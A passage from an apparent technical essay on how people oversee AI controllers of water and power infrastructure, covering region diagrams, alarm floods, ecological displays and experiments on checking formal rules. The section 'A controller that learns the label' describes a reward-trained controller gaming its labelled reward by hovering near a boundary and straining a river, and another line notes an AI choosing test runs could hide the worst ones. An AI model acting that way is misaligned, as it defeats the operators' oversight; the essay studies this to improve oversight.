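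The controller with the two rules passes this part of the test using only the five labels. Its diagram has no arrow out of Normal and exactly one out of every other region, so the label determines the next region whatever pump rate the neural network outputs. A supervisor that enforces the rules therefore makes the plant easier to display as well as safer.

Buttons can fail the test too. Suppose the reservoir has a drain valve that works at any level, but its button appears only in Overflow-risk. An operator who sees "High" would not know that draining is possible, and could waste the 40 minutes or more that the water takes to reach 9 m. Or suppose the circuit breaker has shut the pump down for four hours, but the screen still offers "Start pump". The operator presses the button and discovers much later that the level is still falling. Displaying "Pump locked until 14:20" would prevent this.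 Mussi and colleagues say that grid operators also need to know in real time which actions are available, including any cooldown before equipment can switch.

The test covers only the information on the screen. Oishi and colleagues state that they assume the user can and does process everything displayed. Anyone who uses the test also has to assume that the instruments are accurate.

### Events as alarms

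Neither assumption held at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, a control valve was shut while the control system indicated it was open. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that the operators eventually realised something was wrong and tried to vent the excess fluid to a flare, but the flare system was overloaded and a corroded pipe gave way, releasing about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid. The explosion caused 26 injuries, and the refinery cost about £48 million to rebuild.

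In its full 1997 investigation report, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. Two operators had to recognise and act on an average of one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's summary lists the excessive number of alarms among the reasons the response was less effective, along with control-panel graphics that gave no overview of the process.

Engineers often judge alarm systems against EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives two of its benchmarks: an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Milford Haven had about 25 times as many alarms as the second benchmark allows. Human Factors 101 also quotes an account of an Esso site where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift,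 compared with the 72 allowed by the benchmark for steady operation. The American standard ISA-18.2 likewise treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood.

Human Factors 101 admits that many hazardous sites would struggle to meet these figures. But EEMUA's *avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* reports that HSE endorsed the guide's third edition as proportionate and reasonable, so the figures are hard to dismiss as merely an ideal.

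The designer of a region model has to decide which of its events should sound an alarm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says operators should have time to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition escalates. A fall from Normal to Low meets this condition if the operator has instructions for it. A rise from Low back to Normal needs no response, so it belongs in the log. If an event needs a faster response than any person can give, the designer should automate the response and have the system tell the operator afterwards.

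The regions that software needs for a proof would be a poor basis for alarms. The proof for the simpler controller splits Normal by pump setting, so every pump switch is an event. At a steady demand of 0.75 metres per hour, the water takes 1.6 hours to rise from 5 to 7 m and about 2.7 hours to fall back. That makes about 11 switches a day, or 112 for ten such reservoirs. If each switch raised an alarm, events that need no action would use up more than three-quarters of an operator's daily allowance of 144 alarms.

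Even with coarse labels, a single cause can set off many alarms. If a power cut stops ten pumps while all ten reservoirs stand just above 4 m, ten alarms for Low may arrive within minutes. It would be more useful to tell the overseer in one message that power has failed at ten sites, and to give the earliest time any of the reservoirs could reach Empty-risk.

### A level that hovers at a boundary

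A single reservoir can produce dozens of events within minutes. Suppose wind raises ripples 10 centimetres from crest to trough, one every 4 seconds, and the gauge follows them. With the pump off and demand at its highest, the average level takes six minutes to fall from 4.05 to 3.95 m. During that time the gauge reading drops below 4 m about 90 times, and each drop is an event from Normal to Low.

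A dead band stops this by using different thresholds for entering and leaving a region. The display changes to Low when the reading falls below 4.0 m, and back to Normal only when it rises above 4.2 m. Because the ripples are smaller than the 0.2 m gap, the overseer receives one alarm instead of 90. The thermostat in the heated room avoids chatter in the same way.

In exchange, some reports arrive late. Under the two rules the water may rise by as little as 0.2 metres an hour, so the display could keep showing Low for an hour after the level has passed 4 m. This delay is fairly harmless because it postpones only the news that the level has recovered. If the designer instead put the gap below the boundary, with Low starting at 3.8 m and ending at 4.0 m, the warning would be 12 minutes late at the fastest rate of fall. At the upper boundary, starting the High label at 8.2 m instead of 8 m could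 use up 8 of the 40 minutes before an overflow. The gap should therefore lie on the safe side of each boundary, so that it delays only the end of a warning.

Even then, a dead band can hide an important event. Suppose the water rises from 3.9 to 4.1 m, then falls back to 3.9 m because the pump is worn. Under the two rules this second fall is an impossible event, but the display stays on Low, so it shows no event. The software that checks for impossible events should therefore use the gauge reading instead of the label, and the log should record when the water crossed the boundary and when the label changed.

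Some designers use a time delay instead, and change the label only when the reading has stayed below 4 m for, say, a minute. This works for ripples on a reservoir. But a disturbance on a power grid can be over in less than a minute, and the delay would then suppress the warning altogether.

### Showing the physics instead of the label

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen would question the use of named states. In *Ecological Interface Design* (1992), they distinguish events that operators meet often, rarer events that designers have anticipated, and events that nobody anticipated. Labels and procedures help with the anticipated events. For unanticipated events, they want the display to show the physical constraints that still hold, such as the conservation of mass and energy, so that operators can work out what is wrong.

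An ecological display of the reservoir would show inflow as one bar and outflow as another below it. A line joining the ends of the bars would lean one way when the level should be rising and the other way when it should be falling. A column beside the bars would show the water level, with marks at 2 and 9 m. With the worn pump and peak demand, the operator would see at once that outflow exceeds inflow, while the five-region display could go on showing Normal for hours.

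HSE came to a similar view after Milford Haven, where fluid was entering part of the plant and not leaving. Its investigation report recommended that displays give an overview of the process, with summaries of mass and volume balances where appropriate. The display had shown the wrong position for the valve, but comparing inflow with outflow could have exposed the blockage.

The longest controlled trial used a simulated plant with two reservoirs, whose operators had to supply water at set rates and temperatures. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1996), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Ecological Interface Design on Skill Acquisition*, had six people run it almost daily for six months. Half used a conventional display of the equipment and its settings, and half used an ecological display that added flows and balances. Average completion times were much the same for both groups,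 but people with the conventional display occasionally took about twice as long as usual, even after more than five months of practice.

In a later trial, *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control*, Burns, Skraaning and colleagues (2008) gave licensed nuclear crews traditional, advanced or ecological displays on a reactor simulator. They measured situation awareness, roughly how well the crews understood what the plant was doing. The ecological displays gave an advantage only in scenarios beyond those the plant was designed for. This fits Vicente and Rasmussen's theory, but it also means such a display may bring little benefit on most days.

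There are good objections to this evidence. Three people per group is very few. The ecological display in the six-month trial also contained more information than the display it was compared with, so the trial does not separate the effect of the graphics from that of the extra data. Collecting that data also requires sensors. In *Minimal Instrumentation May Compromise Failure Diagnosis With an Ecological Interface* (2004), Reising and Sanderson found that the benefit for diagnosing faults depended on how well the plant was instrumented. A water company with no flow meter on its pump would have to draw the inflow bar from the controller's request, so the worn pump would look healthy.

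A more serious problem for an AI-controlled plant is that the people in the six-month trial learned how the plant behaved by working the valves themselves, whereas an overseer may go months without touching anything. The trials also compared ecological displays with conventional ones, and neither kind came with a proof that certain events cannot happen.

An overseer of ten reservoirs could use both designs. Ten labels fit on one screen and show where to look. Labels also suit plans, because software can search the regions for every possible outcome. Clicking a label could open the bars and the column for that reservoir. Power engineers have done some of the groundwork for larger plants. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite work by Hilliard and colleagues that uses work domain analysis, the method on which ecological displays are based, to link a grid's equipment to its high-level objectives.

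### Time left to act

Neither design helps if the overseer has no time to use it. The table compares how long various systems leave.

| Situation | Time available |
|---|---|
| Reservoir at 4 m, pump off, before Empty-risk | at least 2 hours |
| Reservoir at 8 m, pump at full power, before Overflow-risk | at least 40 minutes |
| Railway after an accident or technical failure, in Mussi and colleagues' account | minutes |
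| Iberian grid on 28 April 2025, from the first major generator losses to collapse | about 27 seconds |
| Driver facing a yellow light, in Oishi and colleagues' example | 4 seconds |

Recognising a warning, choosing a response and carrying it out all use up this time. Nuclear designers often assume that operators will do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes of an accident. By that standard, the reservoir's 40 minutes are barely enough. If a technician needs 25 minutes to reach the site and close the inlet by hand, the last time to decide, in Mussi and colleagues' sense, is 15 minutes after the label changes to High. A live display should count down to that moment, because a countdown to the overflow would encourage the overseer to wait too long.

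The countdown also depends on what the controller does next. At 8.2 m, with the level rising by 0.3 m an hour, the water will reach 9 m in 2 hours and 40 minutes if nothing changes. If the controller fails and runs the pump at full power, the water could reach 9 m in 32 minutes. The screen should show both figures, and the overseer should plan around the shorter one unless a verified supervisor rules it out.

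A designer can also build the human delay into the regions, as Oishi and colleagues did with the driver's reaction time. The latest safe warning level for the reservoir is

9 − 1.5T metres,

where T is the time in hours from the warning until the pump stops or the inlet closes. If the overseer must be woken at home and T is one hour, High has to begin at 7.5 m, just as it would for a pump that took an hour to respond.

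No boundary could have given anyone time to respond during the 27 seconds of the Iberian collapse. ENTSO-E's account reports grid oscillations about half an hour earlier, and operators responded to those, so people can work on that timescale. For events that last seconds, people have to approve the automatic protection in advance, so the screen they use to approve it matters far more than the live display.

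### Control rooms with an AI assistant

Most new control-room designs are for AI systems that advise human operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission system operator. It offers a range of options, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to use the operators' expertise and keep them from relying on the tool too much or too little.

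This approach would show the overseer the benefits and risks of the plan to fill the reservoir to 7.8 m. The electricity is cheaper, and the extra 0.8 m would supply the town for at least 48 minutes if the pump failed. But the overseer could have 32 minutes less warning of an overflow if the pump failed to switch off. The label Normal doesn't include any of this information. A comparison takes longer to read than a recommendation, however, so it suits decisions that the overseer has hours to make.

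Antoine Marot of the French grid operator RTE and colleagues have proposed an assistant that sends the operator an alarm in advance when its confidence in its own action is low. The operator can then prepare to take over before the problem arrives. However, the assistant sends no alarm when it is confident but wrong. A check for impossible events does not depend on the assistant's confidence, so a control room should have both the alarm and the check. Low-confidence alarms also count towards the limit of one alarm in ten minutes, and an assistant that often has low confidence could cause an alarm flood.

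Leyli-abadi and colleagues also list four ways an interface can support its users. *Transparency* means explaining the AI system's assistance. *Exploration* lets people investigate for themselves. A region model suits this well because an overseer can start from any region, simulate a failure of the pump and follow the arrows. *Animation* requires people to reflect or contribute, so the overseer might have to name the next region before seeing the forecast. *Mirroring* shows people patterns in their own behaviour. For example, overseers might start reading plans before approving them if they learned that they had approved each of the last 200 in under ten seconds.

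The framework also includes a function that selects how the human and the AI system interact. A control room might use it to let the AI controller act alone overnight and only advise during the day. The division of work is then itself a mode, so Degani and Heymann's test applies to it. If the overseer believes the controller is waiting for approval when it is already pumping, they will predict the wrong next region and may not think to intervene, even if the water level on the screen is accurate. The screen should show who is in control as prominently as the water level, and should require the overseer to acknowledge every change of control.

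## Testing whether people can check the model

Degani and Heymann's test can show that a screen contains enough information to predict the next region, but it can't show that anyone will use that information. The case for region models depends on the claim that an overseer with the diagram will find faults in an AI controller that they would miss with the simulator alone.

The reservoir's simpler controller has a fault of this kind, because it never restarts the pump after a breakdown at 3 m. An overseer with only the simulator will find the fault if they think of starting a run at 3 m with the pump off. In a diagram that covers breakdowns, the only arrow out of "Low, pump off" leads to Empty-risk.

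An experimenter could measure four things: understanding (knowing what the arrow stands for), prediction (saying which region comes after "Low, pump off"), detection (recognising the fault and refusing to approve the controller), and confidence (how sure the overseer feels). An overseer might predict Empty-risk correctly but approve the controller because they assume somebody else deals with breakdowns. A clear diagram might also make overseers more confident without helping them detect the fault, and the company would then rely more on approvals that were no better than before.

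### Rules that people approve too easily

The closest experiment to this claim tested written rules instead of diagrams. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) used signal temporal logic, a language for rules about quantities that change over time. For example, "the level stays below 9 m for the next 24 hours" becomes G[0,24](h < 9), where G means "always". Researchers often call such rules interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic, but none had tested its rules on anyone except its own authors.

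They asked 62 adults, some of them experts, to judge rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw a starting position and a set of rules limiting how the blue team could move, then had to say whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. The possible answers were "yes", "no, because no plan can obey the rules", and "no, because some plan that obeys the rules would lose". An overseer checking whether every path in a diagram avoids Overflow-risk has to answer the same kind of question.

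On average, participants got 45 per cent of their 30 cases right. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The 45 per cent slightly understates how well participants would do as overseers, because they scored nothing for rejecting an invalid specification for the wrong reason, whereas a real overseer who did so would still have kept it out of use.

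Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English or as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They felt slightly surer when they were right, but the difference was too small to make confidence a useful guide to accuracy. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Knowledge of formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28).

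This is good evidence that a precise rule isn't necessarily readable. It is weaker evidence about region models, because software can search a diagram for every path to Overflow-risk, so the overseer does not have to imagine them. The participants were also new to the task and risked only a small payment by approving bad rules.

### What "until" leaves out

Some misreadings come from ordinary words that have a more specific meaning in logic. In linear temporal logic, which has no clock times, the rule "the pump runs until the level reaches 7 m" means that the level must reach 7 m at some point and that the pump must run at every moment before then. The rule does not require the pump to stop at 7 m, so a controller that keeps pumping and floods the road still obeys it.

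In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students and researchers over two years and found two ways that people misread "until". In one round, half of the 57 students missed that the awaited event must happen. Fifteen of that round's translations into English assumed that the first condition had to end, which for the reservoir would mean that the pump had to stop. A few of the 29 researchers made the same mistakes.

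Writing rules was harder than reading them. The students got 23 per cent of their translations from logic into English wrong, and 47 per cent of those from English into logic. The researchers got 15 and 28 per cent wrong. If a water company's engineers write the requirements, they may therefore make more errors than the overseers who read them.

Judging whether a single run obeys a formula is easier than describing a formula in English or writing one. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested groups that ranged from beginners to researchers connected with a specialist symposium. The beginners, who had a textbook but no lecture on the subject, were wrong about 27 per cent of the time when they judged runs, 48 per cent when they described formulas in English and 66 per cent when they wrote them. The symposium group was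 wrong 8, 20 and 34 per cent of the time on the same tasks. This is a reason to show overseers particular runs as well as general rules.

A diagram of labelled boxes joined by arrows doesn't use the word "until", but people can still misread it. For example, they might think an arrow to a recovery state means the system will recover, when it means only that the system can. The surveys used formulas and runs rather than diagrams, so they don't show how often people make this mistake.

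### Graphs of what a controller has learned

Research on explaining learned controllers comes closer to region models. A policy is the rule by which a controller chooses its actions. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how to summarise a policy as a graph of abstract states. The method groups states in which the policy takes the same action and certain important features have the same values. It also records which features separated the groups, so that software can use them to describe each group. For the reservoir, one group might be "level below 5 m, pump on". The method builds the graph from observed transitions, so the graph can leave out a rare event, as can any diagram learned from runs.

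*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about coordination better with a new kind of summary than with such graphs. Twenty people used both formats to answer questions about teams of AI agents that each followed their own policy. The graph format showed a graph of abstract states for each agent, side by side, with the agent's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. The new format was meant to show how the agents' tasks fitted together. People's ratings showed only a limited preference for it, possibly because the graphs looked like familiar flowcharts.

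The result is weak evidence because it comes from only twenty people, with an average age of 22. But it fits the earlier example in which reservoir B draws its water from reservoir A, and the separate diagrams for the two reservoirs did not show the conflict. Overseers who like separate diagrams may not notice what the diagrams leave out.

Other experiments also measure performance separately from opinion. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared charts with animated images, counting correct answers separately from ratings. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people said which of two summaries they preferred, and in a second task they watched three short videos and matched a summary to the right agent. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) had people predict what an agent would do in situations its summary left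 out. An experimenter could test prediction on the reservoir in the same way, by showing people what the controller does only between 5 and 7 m and then asking what it will do at 3 m.

But none of these tasks requires people to judge whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable. Someone could learn to predict that a controller fills the reservoir to 8.9 m every night and see nothing wrong with it.

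### Finding planted faults

Software researchers test detection by planting faults and counting how many of them people find. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 35 people looked for small changes that the experimenters had made to code.

| Who wrote the code | Changes found | Time per change |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| The participant with a language model's help | 80% | 60 seconds |
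| Somebody else | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

An overseer who receives a finished diagram is in the same position as the people in the last row. This suggests that overseers should help choose the regions and labels, even if software could do it faster. However, people who wrote the code could spot some changes by remembering the original. Memory would not help them find their own mistakes, such as forgetting that the pump can fail.

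### Training and counterexamples

Supporters of formal models can fairly reply that most of these people were novices working without help. A real overseer would have training and software that finds the awkward cases. There is some evidence on both.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the capture-the-flag experiment, tested whether people check rules better if they have to work through examples. Its 55 participants judged whether a set of rules would always win a similar game, this time with only two possible answers. One group just judged the rules. Two other groups had to draw routes for the robot first, and one of these also had software that rejected any route that broke the rules. Participants in these two groups had to draw three winning routes before approving the rules, but only one losing route before rejecting them.

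| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken. Only about 15 people per group remained after some gave up, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of 10 percentage points. It also lasted a single session. Siu and colleagues cite earlier work in which years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did, so a short course may not be enough.

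The routes are more informative than the averages. When the group without feedback judged bad rules, those who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to find three ways to win, but these routes did not show how the robot could obey the rules and still lose. One participant avoided this mistake by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. An overseer could do the same by asking how a controller that obeyed every rule might still flood the road.

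Software could automate that question. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people a varied set of runs that only just satisfy the rules, but they did not test the idea. Ammann likewise wants ARIA's tools to help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. This is an aim the programme has not yet achieved.

The best evidence that examples help comes from a slightly different task, choosing between several versions of a rule. Prasad and Austen (2026) describe a tool for this task called PICK.

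1. A person describes in English what they want, and a language model writes several candidate formulas.
2. The software compares the candidates and finds runs that one allows and another forbids.
3. The person says whether each run is acceptable, and the software discards the candidates that disagree.

For the reservoir, one candidate formula might let the pump stay on after the level reaches 7 m, and another might require it to stop. The software would show a run in which the water rises past 7 m and over the wall. Anyone who rejects that run rules out the first candidate without reading either formula.

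Prasad and Austen report that PICK works significantly better than showing people the candidates themselves, and that it helps catch cases where no candidate is right. In *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), people with essentially no knowledge of temporal logic judged a median of 8 runs when choosing among three candidates and 13 when choosing among nine. An overseer has time to judge that many runs when approving a controller, but not during an emergency.

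People also make mistakes when they judge runs. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Choose, Don't Label* that people often label examples wrongly, and propose asking them multiple-choice questions about a program's behaviour instead. A long run with many variables would be particularly hard to label. Results also depend heavily on which runs people are shown. If the AI system that designed the controller also picks the runs, it could leave out the worst ones, so a separate program should choose them.

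PICK helps people say what they want, so it is useful for checking labels and boundaries. But its results do not show that people will notice an arrow missing from a finished diagram.

### A trial with operators

None of these experiments combined infrastructure operators, a region model and an AI controller. Most participants were students, volunteers from the public or researchers. The licensed nuclear crews who tried ecological displays had the right experience, but they did not use a region model or oversee an AI controller. The claim that region models help overseers find faults is therefore still an inference from other tasks.

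A direct test would randomly assign control-room operators to two groups, one with only the simulator and the other with the simulator and a correct region model. Both groups would have the same total time, including training. Each operator would review a series of controllers, half of them with a planted fault, such as the failure to restart the pump at 3 m. The claim would be supported if the group with the region model found more of the faults without rejecting many more good controllers.

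*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) used a similar design to test how well students check AI-written solutions to maths problems. Some of the solutions contained planted errors. Each student saw only one of four formats, so that practice with one format could not improve their results with another.

The trial must also test what happens when the diagram is wrong. In a second part, every operator would have a simulator, a written description of the plant and its harms, and a diagram. Half of the diagrams would be correct, and each of the others would contain one fault. There would be three kinds of fault, in equal numbers.

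| Planted fault | Example in the reservoir | How an operator could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing event | A controller without the two rules has no arrow from Normal to Low | Start the simulator at 4 m with the pump off |
| Wrong label | The region from 2 to 4 m is labelled Normal | Compare the label with the list of harms |
| Misplaced boundary | High starts at 8.8 m instead of 8 m | Work out the shortest warning, which is 8 minutes instead of 40 |

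The experimenters should report results for each kind of error separately. A company with a proof that the model is complete can tolerate operators who are poor at finding missing events, but no proof makes up for operators who overlook wrong labels and misplaced boundaries.

Detections and false rejections also need separate figures. Suppose each operator reviews 20 faulty and 20 correct diagrams.

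| Invented operator | Faulty diagrams rejected | Correct diagrams rejected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 50% |
| Cautious | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 75% |
| Trusting | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 75% |

The operator who approves everything scores 50 per cent and detects no faults. The cautious and trusting operators have the same overall score, but the cautious one misses 4 faults and the trusting one misses 9. A rejection should count as a detection only if the operator identifies the planted fault. Otherwise, someone who rejected half the diagrams at random would appear to detect half the faults.

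In practice, far fewer than half of the diagrams would be faulty. If 10 in every 1,000 were, the cautious operator would catch 8 of them but wrongly reject about 297 correct ones. The trusting operator would catch 5 or 6 and wrongly reject about 50. Operators who rarely meet a fault may also look less carefully. Siu and colleagues say it is not yet known how the share of rules people expect to be valid affects how readily they approve them. The trial should therefore include a longer session in which faults are rare and the operators don't know how many to expect.

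The trial would need about 126 operators, 63 in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of revealing a 10-percentage-point improvement in detection rates. This assumes that detection rates vary between operators as much as accuracy did in the first capture-the-flag experiment, where the standard deviation was 20 percentage points. About 16 operators per group would be enough to reveal a 20-point improvement. Few water companies can spare 126 control-room operators, so several would probably have to run the trial together.

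After each decision, the operators should also say how confident they are and, in some cases, predict the next region. If the diagrams help operators predict the next region but not detect failures, the operators may need to practise looking for failures. If the diagrams only raise confidence, the company should not count an operator's approval of the diagram as a safeguard.

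## What the regions leave out, and how that shows

Dividing a plant's states into regions discards information, some of which may matter. An operator who finds every planted fault in a diagram can therefore still miss a danger that the diagram cannot show. The missing information usually leaves traces in the plant's measurements, so an overseer who recognizes them can often notice the gap before it causes harm.

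### Position and speed inside a region

Suppose one reservoir is steady at 6 m, and another is at 7.9 m and rising at 1.5 metres per hour. Both are labelled Normal, but the second will be High in four minutes. A wide spread in how long the plant stays in a region is a sign that the labels leave out such differences. If some visits to Normal end within minutes and others last for days, nobody can judge from the label how much time is left.

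The robustness score that falsifiers use reflects how close the water is to a limit, giving 2 for the first reservoir and 0.1 for the second. It doesn't reflect speed, so water at 7.9 m scores 0.1 whether it is rising or falling. Applying the score to a forecast accounts for speed too. For the requirement "the level stays between 4 and 8 m for the next hour", the steady reservoir still scores 2 if nothing changes, while the rising one reaches 9.4 m and scores −1.4. An overseer could read this number alongside the five labels.

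### A pump that responds late

The proof that water cannot leave Normal under the two rules assumes that the pump responds at once. Suppose instead that the pump keeps to its old setting for τ hours after the controller requests a new one. When the level falls to 5 m with the pump off, the controller requests at least 1.2 metres per hour, but at peak demand the water goes on falling by 1.0 metre for each hour of delay. When the level rises to 7 m with the pump at full power, it can go on rising by 1.5 metres for each hour of delay. Water that starts between 5 and 7 m therefore stays between

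5 − 1.0τ and 7 + 1.5τ metres.

| Delay | Lowest level | Highest level | Events out of Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 m | 7.0 m | none |
| 30 minutes | 4.5 m | 7.75 m | none |
| 50 minutes | 4.17 m | 8.25 m | Normal to High |
| 1.2 hours | 3.8 m | 8.8 m | Normal to High, Normal to Low |

The four-arrow diagram holds for any delay up to 40 minutes. With a delay of 72 minutes, both of the events it rules out can happen, even though the controller obeys the two rules throughout. An engineer who checked only the controller's requests would find nothing wrong.

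A missing variable shows up as dependence on the past. In the slow pump's logs, water at 4.8 m sometimes falls and sometimes rises under the same request and demand. If the engineer sorts those moments by how long ago the level passed 5 m, they will see that the water falls for the first 1.2 hours and rises after that. The length of this delay also helps identify the cause, because few things in a pumping station take just over an hour to respond.

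The quickest repair is to treat the pump's rate as unknown at every boundary. The diagram is then sound for any delay, but both arrows out of Normal return, and they remain even for a pump with a 30-minute delay, where neither event can actually happen.

Adding the pump's actual rate to the state, with a clock that starts when the controller changes its request, is more useful. For the 30-minute delay, the model then shows that the pump can stay off for at most half an hour once the water is below 5 m, so the level stops falling at 4.5 m and neither arrow is needed. For the 1.2-hour delay, both arrows remain, but the one to Low starts only from states where the pump delivers less than the town uses, and the one to High only from states where it delivers more. An overseer who sees "Normal, pump off" at 4.3 m therefore knows to prepare for Low. The diagram needs at least twice as many regions.

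### Causes in another component

Adding detail to one reservoir's diagram does not help if the missing cause is outside that reservoir. Suppose ten pumps share an electricity line that can supply only seven of them at full power. When the electricity price drops, all ten controllers start their pumps, the line trips and every pump stops. Each reservoir's diagram is sound as long as its own pump has power, but none of the ten diagrams includes the line.

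When the regions leave out a shared cause, events in different components happen together more often than chance would explain. If each reservoir entered Low on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, three or more would do so on the same day about once in 24 years, so a single such day is good evidence of a shared cause. Once the engineer has found it, they can fix the model by adding a small separate diagram of the shared quantity, which here is the number of pumps running, with a boundary at seven.

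Sharma and Pursiainen connect this to what safety researchers call normal accidents, in which small disturbances spread through tightly linked systems until the whole system fails. They single out electricity and communications networks, where failures often spread from one kind of infrastructure to another. Their argument comes from the safety literature and has no measurements behind it, but it is a reason to look first at these networks for a variable that separate diagrams share.

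### Between two readings

Suppose the reservoir's gauge sends a reading every 15 minutes. The water can rise by 0.375 m in that time, so it can cross a region narrower than that without any reading falling inside it. The original five regions are wide enough to avoid this. But if the company adds a region called "Close inlet now" from 8.7 to 9 m, the water can be at 8.69 m at one reading and above 9 m at the next. The log then jumps from High to Overflow-risk, and a skipped region is the clearest sign that the readings are too far apart.

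The water level can also cross a boundary and come back between readings, as it can between a simulator's time steps, and this leaves less evidence. The level could spend five minutes above the overflow limit between two consecutive readings of 8.9 m if the pump ran at full power for six minutes at the lowest demand and then stopped as demand peaked. The pump's log would show the burst of pumping, so an investigator should compare it with the level readings whenever those come close to a boundary.

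Infrequent readings also reduce warning time. If the gauge reads 7.99 m, the next reading may be 8.365 m, and an overflow could then be 25 minutes away instead of the 40 minutes that the High boundary was meant to guarantee. The company can take readings more often or fit a float switch that sends a signal as soon as the water reaches 8 m. Otherwise, it can move the warnings inwards by the most the water level can change between readings, so that High starts at a reading of 7.625 m and Low at 4.25 m. The overseer will then get some warnings earlier than necessary.

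### Swings that never cross a boundary

A plant can also misbehave for months inside one region. For example, a controller can obey both rules by running the pump at full power whenever the water is below 6 m and turning it off whenever the water is above. With a delay of τ hours and a steady demand of d metres per hour, the water rises (2 − d)τ metres above 6 m and falls dτ metres below it, so the level swings by 2τ metres whatever the demand.

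A delay of 1.2 hours therefore produces a swing of 2.4 m. Across the full range of demand, the water stays between 4.8 and 7.8 m, so it is always Normal and the log contains no events. The same pump would violate the diagram under a controller that waits until the water reaches 5 or 7 m to act.

The size of the swing reveals the fault, because the pump's delay in hours is half the swing in metres. If the swing grows from 1.0 to 2.4 m over a year, the pump's response has slowed from 30 to 72 minutes. The display could show the size of the last swing beside the level, or the modeller could split Normal into "steady" and "swinging". Either would let the company repair the pump before it changes the controller.

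### A controller that learns the label

No one exploited the missing information in these cases, but a controller trained by reward may. Suppose that in training it earns one point for every hour the water is Normal, minus the cost of electricity. It earns the same point at 6 m as at 7.9 m, so the scores differ only by the cost of electricity, and on nights when electricity is cheap the controller scores best by filling the reservoir almost to the boundary.

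Training can also shift the strain to a quantity that nobody scores. If the pump draws from a river, the controller can raise the reservoir's water level from 4.1 to 7.9 m in about three hours when electricity is cheap, taking river water at more than twice the average rate. This may harm fish downstream even though the reservoir's label stays Normal.

Evidence that controllers trained on labelled regions settle at the regions' edges is indirect. Manganaris and colleagues briefly name reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want, as one cause of unsafe behaviour in learned robot controllers. Direct measurements of controllers settling at region edges are hard to find, so the size of the problem in real plants is unknown.

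An engineer could measure this fairly easily in simulation by retraining the controller with High starting at 7.5 m instead of 8 m. If the water's peak level also drops by half a metre, the controller is tracking the label. In a running plant, the engineer could check how much of the time the water is near a boundary. A strip 0.2 m wide is 5 per cent of Normal's range, so if the water is in the top strip 40 per cent of the time, that needs an explanation.

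The obvious remedy is to reward distance from the boundaries, but the best level depends on how distance is measured. Measured in metres, the best level in Normal is 6 m, from which the water could overflow in two hours. Measured by the shortest time to either harm, it is 4.8 m, from which the water needs at least 2.8 hours to reach Empty-risk or Overflow-risk. Neither measure protects the river, so the company also has to keep monitoring some quantities that are not part of the reward.

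### The Iberian blackout

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. People ran the grid with conventional automation, and the investigators' list of causes includes no AI system. The blackout is a good test of this catalogue because the operators had labelled states, legal limits and plenty of measurements. Experts from two unaffected operators chaired the 49-member investigation panel, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

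The problem was high voltage. On an alternating-current grid, voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Voltage rises when equipment produces reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, does not give the Article 18 state that the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, had declared that morning. The other evidence is mixed. Red Eléctrica describes conditions during the night as normal. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that planners had found no breach of the N-1 criterion, under which a grid must survive the loss of any single element, and this fits the normal state. But *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American electricity research institute EPRI, reports that voltages at several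 places rose into the "emergency operating range" during the morning.

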